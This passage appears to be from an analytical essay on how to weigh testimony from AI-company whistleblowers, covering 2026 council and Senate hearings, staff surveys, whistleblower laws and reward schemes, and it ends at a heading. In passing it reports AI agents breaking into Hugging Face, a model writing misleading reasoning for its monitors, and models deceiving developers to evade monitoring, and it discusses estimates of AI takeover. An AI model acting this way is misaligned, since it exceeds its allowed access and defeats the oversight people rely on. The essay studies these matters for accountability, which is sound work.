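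Saunders's spoken statement covered the security holes in a sentence or two. Much of the rest was forecasts, judgements about OpenAI's priorities and proposals for new laws. A senator who wanted to pursue the security claim would have needed to know which controls had failed, when they had failed and who had reported the failures.

At a hearing on October 5, 2026, the New York City Council heard from both former staff and company representatives. It was the first hearing since 2022 to which all 51 council members were called. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had written to five companies in mid-September. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes how the companies responded, and *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) names the people they sent.

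| Company or former employer | Witness | How the witness came to testify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Shane Cahill, an AI policy director | The company agreed when asked |
| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations | The company agreed after the council threatened a subpoena |
| Google | Alice Friend, an AI policy executive | The company declined, then agreed after the threat |
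| Anthropic | Logan Graham, head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities | The company declined, then agreed hours before its subpoena was due |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Nobody on October 5 | The company missed the hearing despite a subpoena |
| Anthropic, and OpenAI before that | Jacob Coxon, a former researcher | Voluntarily |
| OpenAI | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher | Under subpoena |
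| Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory | Alex Turner, a former researcher | Under subpoena |

Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the company representatives testified under oath. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceXAI had answered its subpoena with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but wouldn't attend. SpaceXAI sent a witness on October 16, after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

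Four of the five companies needed a threat, so outsiders can learn very little about any one of them from its reluctance. They may also have thought the council was bluffing. City & State's *Julie Menin* (2026) notes that earlier councils had rarely used their subpoena power, and that the previous council never used it, even after police officials repeatedly missed its hearings in 2023.

A subpoenaed witness may be willing to testify. Turner had confirmed beforehand that he planned to attend. A former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may prefer a subpoena so that he can say he was legally required to testify.

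The subpoena to SpaceXAI ordered Musk or another representative to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The company could therefore choose its witness. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Stan mentions a demand for documents, so the council would have to question that witness using the information it already had.

### The witness who wasn't involved

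Four days before the hearing, OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers. When asked about this, Dwyer said she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. Dugan, who covered the hearing for The Wall Street Journal, reports that Dwyer then said she did know that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

All of this may be true, and a head of policy would not normally take part in a decision to dismiss researchers. But she was asked about an event and answered by describing a rule, which the company could have broken. The oath made no difference because she knew nothing about the event.

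This can happen without companies planning it. The people who usually deal with legislators know the company's policies but seldom handle dismissals or monitoring logs. Anthropic's choice of Graham was better in this respect, because he ran a team that tested models and could describe some of that work firsthand.

American civil courts partly solve this problem. A party to a lawsuit can list the topics it will ask a company about, and the company must prepare a witness to give the information reasonably available to it on those topics. "I wasn't involved" is not a sufficient answer. A legislature could include a similar list in its summons, or ask for the person who approved the dismissals.

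At an Australian hearing the next day, October 6, an executive conceded that the company's response to a known breach was poor. This is more useful than Dwyer's answer because the executive admitted, against the company's interest, something that had happened. It probably helped that the breach was already known, since the executive couldn't sensibly deny it and questioners could concentrate on what the company did next. But "poor" is a judgement, and outsiders would still need a record of who learned of the breach and when to know how poor the response was.

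Gabriela Castillo Madrid, director of global government affairs at SpaceXAI's parent company, appeared by video as SpaceXAI's witness on October 16. She avoided discussing the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026). Kim had told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

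This time Menin had her own evidence. She said she had used Grok, the company's AI tool, and found that it would produce sexualised images with her face within seconds. She could run that test without the company's permission or records, and it gave good reason to doubt the claim that the company was focused on safety. It supports Kim's account less strongly, because the result would be the same if the company banned such images but enforced the ban badly.

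Menin called the testimony not credible. She had sponsored some of the bills under discussion and spent weeks trying to get the company to appear, so her verdict is one side's assessment, not a finding.

### What an oath, questions and an audience add

An oath makes lying riskier because a witness who lies can be prosecuted. But a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which usually takes records or other witnesses. If a company's records stay closed, the risk of prosecution is much smaller.

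An oath also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which made up most of the ways Ana could be wrong about the monitoring system, and it doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and if he believed that, he kept his oath whether or not it happens.

Questions can expose a vague or second-hand claim if the questioner asks something the witness can answer. Menin asked the four company representatives to put a number on the worst catastrophic risk. The Indian Express quotes Dwyer's reply that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none was remotely acceptable. Menin concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk and called their answers "troubling at best".

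Her frustration is understandable, but a number wouldn't have helped much, since nobody could have checked it. A better question is "How many times since May has one of your models reached the internet without permission?", because the answer is in the company's logs. Casar had asked OpenAI a very similar question in writing. A witness who claimed not to know could at least promise to find out by a certain date.

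Another tense exchange was about Altman's remark, published by Politico the day before, that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. Questioners without internal documents have to rely on press reports, which a company's lawyers also read, so the witness can arrive with a prepared answer.

Turner's account to the council of a deal between Google and the Pentagon is much easier to check. He said he had tried to stop the deal by sending Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports the account with all the names.

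Turner knows firsthand what he sent, but he is less well placed to know how far Dafoe and Larter got, unless they told him. The emails would show when each person received the proposal and what they said about it. A council member who had them could have asked Google's representative to explain a particular reply, making it harder for her to answer with a general statement about policy.

Coxon also made one claim that records could test. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." Anthropic had already reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The claim about checking is more worrying, and review logs could partly test it. They would show how long people spent on each change and how often they asked for corrections, but not how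 carefully they read the code.

Some testimony from former insiders isn't inside information. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He was right. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years earlier and could have learned this from public reports, so his testimony shouldn't count as a second source for it.

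When testimony is public, the audience can correct it, as the UN commission on North Korea hoped when it published its hearings, but publicity can also introduce mistakes. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that Coxon left Anthropic alarmed by what he saw in three years at the lab. He had been there for four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and the three years included his time at OpenAI.

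### Coxon's claim about his colleagues

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X that drew more than 125 million views. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces them at length. In the most quoted sentence, he said of "the people building AI" that they "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

This sentence makes a claim about what other people believe, but most readers will also take it as a warning that AI could kill everyone. Somebody could check the claim about beliefs by asking the people concerned, but the warning could be false even if every AI researcher sincerely believed it.

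The claim about beliefs is vague. "The people building AI" could mean nearly all of them or only the ones Coxon knew, and "could" might mean a chance of one in two or one in a thousand. Coxon narrowed the claim later in the same posts, when he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is hard to reconcile with everybody building AI being frightened of it.

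Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. This is useful support from someone who still worked at the company, but his decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's period ends in about 2030. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that his worry was about much more capable systems that AI might help build.

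Other former staff have estimated the chances of different outcomes. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Coxon told the council that losing control was more likely than not, but said only that this "could" end in extinction. Averaging these estimates would be misleading, because people could survive a takeover and the forecasts don't share a deadline.

Coxon added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He could have heard this himself, so he is a better witness to it than to the rest of his statement. An investigator could confirm it by comparing particular executives' messages to colleagues with their public statements from the same month.

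His posts don't allege any specific misconduct at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that the pressure to win would make it cut corners later. His admission to Axios makes him more believable, since it weakens his own case. Anyone who cites his resignation as evidence that Anthropic broke its safety rules is claiming more than he did.

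### How many people agree, and with what

Several letters and reports appear to count people who share Coxon's fears. They count quite different things.

The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, the other two had ties to Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. The letter mentioned human extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI, but its requests were for companies to stop punishing criticism and let staff raise concerns safely. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 0.1% could consistently have signed it.

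In July 2026 more than a thousand staff of leading companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown. That number is a minimum for how many were willing to back the request, but we can't tell from it what share of staff agreed. If the companies had 20,000 eligible employees (an invented figure), a thousand would be 5%. The other 95% would include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter, and some who agreed but feared for their jobs.

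A signature on an open letter doesn't show how likely the signer thinks any particular outcome is. One person may want a slowdown because they fear extinction, and another because they fear unemployment or are exhausted. Some may sign because their colleagues did.

In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were increasingly worried about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

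"More than two dozen" therefore describes the sourcing of the whole article, not of any one claim in it. Головне в Україні's fuller summary, *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються, що нові моделі ШІ можуть стати надто*, attributes to a single researcher the warning that much smarter models could successfully deceive people, and to "several" employees the complaint that executives were losing sight of the dangers. The article's most important factual claim is that a model wrote misleading reasoning for its human monitors, and the summary doesn't give the number of sources who had personally seen this.

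Reporters also find sources by looking for people with something to say. If the two companies had 8,000 staff between them and only 1% wanted to stop training, that would be 80 people, easily enough for an article. The report is good evidence that some insiders are seriously worried, but poor evidence of how many are.

One report can look like several when news outlets summarise it in different words. Mint wrote that researchers and executives were divided, while Daily Sabah wrote that "many employees" had doubts. Both were summarising Axios, so the different wording adds no evidence.

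Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow or withhold releases even at a cost. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. These replies fit the report's general picture but don't confirm its details. Anthropic's later behaviour is more informative. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay makes it more likely that the worries were real, and is some evidence against the fear that executives would always put profit first.

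Surveys can be more informative than letters because they also count people who disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues (2024), reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and many respondents worked at universities. The survey took place in 2023, so it can't confirm what Coxon said about people building AI at two companies in 2026.

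| Count | Number | Whom it drew on | How they came to be included | What they endorsed or said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | 13 | Current and former staff, mostly of OpenAI | They chose to sign | Companies should protect staff who raise concerns about risk |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,000 | Staff of leading AI companies | They chose to sign | AI development should slow down |
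| Axios's report, November 2026 | More than two dozen | People familiar with discussions inside AI companies | They spoke to reporters | No single statement; they disagreed about whether to stop training |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2,778 | Authors of papers at leading AI venues | Researchers contacted them and about 15% replied | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction |

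A survey could test Coxon's claim by asking a random sample of technical staff at each company to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030. An outside pollster would have to run it, and staff would have to trust that their managers couldn't see individual answers.

The response rate would matter a great deal. Suppose the pollster asks 1,000 people, 200 reply, and 120 of those say the chance is at least 10%. That is 60% of those who replied, but the true share of the 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, depending on what the other 800 think. If 900 replied and 540 gave that answer, the share would be between 54% and 64%. Companies could help by giving the pollster a staff list and encouraging everyone to answer.

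### Why agreement doesn't establish the danger

If such a survey found that most of Anthropic's staff shared Coxon's fear, it would confirm his claim about them, but it would be much weaker evidence that the fear was justified.

People at one company have read many of the same papers, watched the same demonstrations and chosen to work there. Anthropic has always presented itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it presumably attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. Suppose there is a 90% chance that most of its staff would think so if the danger were serious, and a 70% chance if it weren't. Learning that most of them do think so would then raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of serious danger from 10% to only about 12.5%.

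Selection can also work in the other direction. Researchers who think the risk is intolerable may refuse to join such a company, or leave as Coxon did, and those who remain may find it uncomfortable to believe that their work could kill people. A survey of current staff could therefore understate how worried a neutral group of equally well-informed people would be.

A change of mind is more informative than a long-held opinion. If researchers who had dismissed the risk for years became worried after using a particular unreleased model, their old opinions can't explain the worry. An interviewer could ask what they saw, and then ask the company for the test results. If twenty people changed their minds after the same frightening demonstration, they would all be relying on the same piece of evidence.

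It also helps to separate what staff can observe from what they predict. Hubinger's concern depends partly on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Staff have much better information about that speed than outsiders do. But nobody has built a superintelligent system, so staff have less of an advantage over a well-read outsider in predicting how one would behave.

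### What speakers stand to gain or lose

At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley said that executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. He thought the four witnesses that day had less of one. He was probably right, but former staff can have interests other than money.

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and that he left with none, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, particularly against the theory that warnings about AI are a way of advertising it. But he would still have a financial interest in OpenAI if he kept any shares from his time there.

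Resigning also made him famous within days. Fame can bring a new career, and someone who has publicly predicted disaster may find it hard to back down. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, an organisation that presumably gets more attention when people worry about AI. Mitchell was working for Hugging Face when she testified about the industry, though she did so in a personal capacity. These facts don't make their statements false, and people often take such jobs because of what they already believe.

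One of Menin's bills in New York would add a direct financial motive by giving whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies over violations they report. This could tempt someone to exaggerate, but whistleblowers would be paid only if the city recovered a fine, so they would earn nothing from an accusation that did not hold up under investigation.

Companies have mixed motives too. Anthropic warned in its filing for a public share offering that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. The warning could be a way to advertise a powerful product. Companies also list many risks in such filings so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what the company's leaders privately believe.

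Suppose Ana is angry with her manager, and her anger raises the chance that she would make her claim from 0.8 to 0.9 if it is true and from 0.2 to 0.45 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, so someone who gave the claim a 10% chance before hearing her should raise that to 18% instead of 31%. If she would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if her anger made her more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, which would be very odd.

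Motives and circumstances also affect who speaks. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives, some of them among the world's most highly paid and sought-after scientists. These researchers can probably find another job within days. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the company can't take the same risk, but may know more about what the monitoring system was doing on a particular night.

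## What the law requires of an employee who reports a danger

Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee who had reasonable cause to believe her report, even if it was false. Reasonable cause is one of the lower standards of proof, and whether she meets it depends on what she knew when she made the report.

Suppose Ana's job is to assess risks from her company's models, and the company has published a promise to monitor the models during dangerous tests. A week after her manager complains that the monitor slows the tests down, her dashboard shows it offline for three hours one night. She tells California's attorney general that the company broke its promise. Months later, investigators obtain the logs and find that the monitor ran all night and only the dashboard had lost its connection.

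Ana had reasonable cause, so the company couldn't lawfully punish her for the report even though she was wrong. But her report is now almost worthless as evidence about the monitor. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding such logs with the monitor on, and a 1% chance with it off (because someone had altered them), the logs lower the probability that her claim is true from 31% to about 0.5%.

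If the company fired Ana and she won a lawsuit over it, the verdict would show that she had reasonable grounds for her report and that the company punished her for making it. It wouldn't show that the monitor had been off, because a company can punish someone for a mistaken report as easily as for a true one. Many readers of the headline would still assume that the court had confirmed her claim.

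Under comparable federal laws, US courts generally require both that the employee believed the report and that someone with the same training and information could reasonably have believed it. A specialist who knew that the dashboard often lost its connection would therefore have a weaker case than a newcomer who didn't.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The new whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, a critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a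 catastrophe materially more likely.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has violated the law's transparency rules, which require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

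Ana would find it much easier to report a broken promise, because she can compare the published framework with what she saw. She would struggle to show that three hours without monitoring endangered more than 50 people.

The danger test also leaves out some serious harms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

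Most of the hundreds of engineers in Saunders's testimony probably wouldn't count as covered employees under SB 53, since their jobs were to build models, not to assess risks. An older section of California's Labor Code still protects other employees who report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. So an ordinary engineer would be protected if she reported that her company had broken its own security framework, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she reported a catastrophic danger when no rule had been broken.

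Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so a court might have to decide whether Congress counts when an employee speaks to a Senate subcommittee, as Saunders did.

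Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. These records could later help an outside investigator a great deal by showing what the company's leaders knew and when.

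An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. The company could therefore lose even if its explanation was somewhat more likely than not to be true.

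In a dispute like the one over Balesni, Korbak and Wang, the researchers would first have to show that they had made protected reports. Warnings to their managers might qualify, but messages to METR or Greenblatt wouldn't. If a court then found that protected reports had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI could no longer rely on an unexplained "breach of trust" to justify them.

### The European Union's directive

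Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports that someone has broken the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* sets out. The 2019 Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. Ana would keep this protection too, despite her mistake about the dashboard.

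The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, including former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants. But it applies only to breaches of EU law, so it doesn't help someone who fears a danger that breaks no rule. Sayidali and colleagues describe the same problem with ordinary American laws, which did little for the signatories of *A Right to Warn* because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

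Unlike SB 53, the Directive can protect someone who goes to the press. In general, she must first report to the authorities and receive no appropriate response in time, normally three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little chance of working, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. A journalist should ask which of these applies. If the source reported to an authority first, there is a dated record of what she said before any publicity.

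The European AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it anonymously, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* states that members of the public must use a separate form and give their names. The Directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began only on August 2, 2026, according to *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025), so staff who used the channel in its first eight months did so without that protection.

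An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, but she may find it hard to enforce European protections against an employer in California. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme may protect Americans who report to the AI Office, but only if they follow a separate procedure.

### Bills in Washington and New York

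The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover Saunders's claim about model theft almost exactly. It would protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. They wouldn't have to show that anyone had stolen it. The bill would cover former employees and contractors, and it would protect reports to any member or committee of Congress, as well as to regulators, law enforcement and managers.

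The bill would also protect reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, and of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue for removing the words about responding, because employees would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. Employees would in fact need only a reasonable belief about each, which is a lighter burden than proof. But Ana might not know what executives did after she warned them, so the objection is still a good one.

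Gitau and colleagues point out another gap in the bill, which wouldn't protect most researchers at outside evaluation groups who learn that a developer left bad results out of a report. These researchers are usually neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. The bill also wouldn't protect someone who told the public after every official channel had failed.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

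Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect SB 53. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that, according to one sponsor's office, an earlier version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that a new version would override only less strict state laws.

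New York State's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and creates an office to enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The main protection for staff comes from an older law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers people who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including elected local bodies such as the New York City Council.

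A New York City Council bill would create a similar rule for AI. It would protect employees and certain contractors who report conduct they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. The council hadn't passed the bill when the outlet reported on the October hearing.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Former staff | Contractors | Anonymous reports |
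| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No express protection | No express protection | Large developers must accept them internally |
| EU Directive, for reports about the AI Act | In force | Protected | Protected | The AI Office accepts them, and reporters keep their protection if someone later identifies them |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Protected | Protected | No specific rule |
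| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Protected | Protected if they work as individuals | No specific rule |

Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. If nobody at the company knew who made a report, the company can plausibly say it fired the person for something else.

### Paying for reports

Menin's plan to share fines with whistleblowers would let members of the public complain to the city's consumer and worker protection department about violations of its AI rules. The person who complained could receive 25% of any money the city recovered as a result.

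The argument for paying employees who report dangers is that reporting can ruin a career and existing laws offer only partial compensation. The federal AI bill would give employees who prove retaliation their jobs back and twice the pay they lost, but they might wait years for this, and Gitau and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would recover unvested shares. The bill offers no reward for reporting, but the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large securities cases, and people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act.

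The New York reward might be too small to persuade many AI researchers to report. Another bill in the package caps the fine at $25,000 per violation, so the 25% reward would be at most $6,250. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, about as much as the maximum reward for 320 violations. The reward would be much larger if the city counted each customer or each sale as a separate violation.

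The main worry is that rewards would encourage false or careless reports. Imagine that 1,000 employees see something that looks like a violation, and 100 of them are right. Without a reward, 4% of those who are right and 1% of those who are wrong file a report. With a reward, 12% of those who are right file one, but the effect on those who are wrong could be small or large.

| Illustrative case | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
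| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Reward attracts few mistaken reports (2%) | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Reward attracts many mistaken reports (6%) | 12 | 54 | 18% |

In the last case the city learns of three times as many real violations as it would without a reward, but it has to check five times as many reports. An agency with plenty of investigators might welcome this. A newspaper reader who hears about one of the reports should be more sceptical of it than if there were no reward.

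Paying employees only when the city recovers a fine discourages them from inventing violations, but an employee could still wait for violations to accumulate so that the fine is larger, or file a weak report because filing is easy and might earn a reward. Protection against retaliation can also encourage strategic reporting, even without payment, since an employee who expects to lose her job may report a problem first so that her dismissal looks like retaliation.

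Rewards also favour claims that lead to fines. An employee could earn money for reporting that a company had skipped a required safety check, but not for a well-founded warning about a danger that no law covers. A reward seems reasonable for violations that investigators can confirm from records, as long as the investigators know about the employee's financial interest and don't base a finding on that employee's testimony alone.

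### What happens after a report

California's attorney general doesn't have to investigate a report from an AI company employee. SB 53 lets the office pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, but the office must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The attorney general can subpoena company records under the state's general investigative powers and can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules.

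Outsiders probably won't learn what happened, because SB 53 exempts employee reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information. If the summary counts 40 reviewed reports, readers won't know whether Ana's was among them, and the count won't mean that 40 dangers were confirmed.

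Officials could compare a staff report with the incident notices that companies file with New York State. Companies must notify the state of major safety incidents within 72 hours, according to 世界新聞網's *紐約市議會推AI監管 擬設「緊急終止開關」、獎勵吹哨者*. If an employee describes an incident in detail and the company never filed a notice, officials know which records to ask for. The missing notice isn't strong evidence against the company, because there would also be no notice if the incident hadn't happened.

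In Europe, the Directive requires national authorities to follow up reports diligently and normally give feedback within three months. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. A report to the AI Office could therefore be much more useful than an open letter, because the office can ask for the logs that would show whether the employee is right.

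The federal bill would create a procedure for investigating retaliation, but not the reported danger. An employee would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. The department might establish why a company fired Ana without finding out whether the monitor was on. Congress could investigate the monitor separately, and its committees can subpoena records, but an individual member such as Casar can only request them.

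Employees take a greater legal risk by lying than by making an honest mistake. The Directive requires EU countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. SB 53 has no such penalty, but someone who knows a report is false doesn't have reasonable cause to believe it, so the law doesn't protect them from dismissal. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The federal AI bill would use the complaint procedure from an airline safety law, under which someone who brings a retaliation complaint in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

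SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that category. This is a weak deterrent, but it is a reason to take a precise written denial a little more seriously than a vague one.

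### What contracts keep witnesses from saying

Confidentiality agreements restrict which facts employees can disclose, and non-disparagement agreements restrict criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Grassley has said that AI companies' alleged use of such terms discourages current and former staff from reporting problems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

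SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would prevent companies from making people sign away its protections, but Gitau and colleagues think it should also ban agreements that discourage reporting, as an existing rule does for reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such a ban, a company could keep an unenforceable clause in its contracts and rely on staff not knowing it was unenforceable.

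Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives people a general right to tell the public what they know. Federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this doesn't cover a newspaper interview. So Ana may be free to give the attorney general a ticket number, a model's name and a copy of her manager's message, but her lawyer may tell her to say publicly only that she has "serious concerns about monitoring". A former employee may be even vaguer, because SB 53 doesn't make clear whether she still counts as an employee.

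Listeners shouldn't treat this vagueness as evasion, because Ana's lawyer may have told her not to name the ticket. If she were free to speak, she might name it 80% of the time when her claim is true and 20% when it is false, so not naming it would lower belief in her claim from 31% to 10%. If her lawyer has told her not to, she might name it only 10% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, so not naming it should lower belief only to about 30%.

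But a witness who has no more details can also claim that a contract prevents her from sharing them. An investigator can ask whether she has given the details to someone who may lawfully receive them, and whether she would let that person confirm that she did. If she refuses to share them even with her own lawyer or the attorney general, the contract is no longer a good explanation for her silence, although she may still be afraid.

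A contract that forbids former employees to criticise a company can also make it look better than it is, because they can still praise it. An interviewer should therefore ask people who praise a former employer whether they signed such a contract. They may not be free to answer. OpenAI's old agreement, for example, also forbade people to mention that it existed.

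## Checks that need only partial access

A contract may stop a witness from naming a document in public, but an investigator who learns that the document exists can ask the company for it. She may be able to settle a claim with a few interviews, one record or one answer from a trusted reviewer, without searching the whole laboratory.

Suppose Dana, who tests models at an AI company, says the company released a model on March 10 without a required safety test. In its published safety framework, which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company commits to testing before every release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company replies that it honoured all its commitments.

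That reply is too vague to check. The investigator should start by asking the company to declare in writing which version of the model it tested, on what date, and who approved the results. Charnock and colleagues make a similar case for routine disclosures about internal models, which give outsiders a record to compare with later claims. The company declares that its biosecurity team tested the final version on March 3 and that a manager approved the results two days later. It should commit to these details before the interviews, because otherwise it could adjust them to fit what the staff say.

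### Interviewing staff

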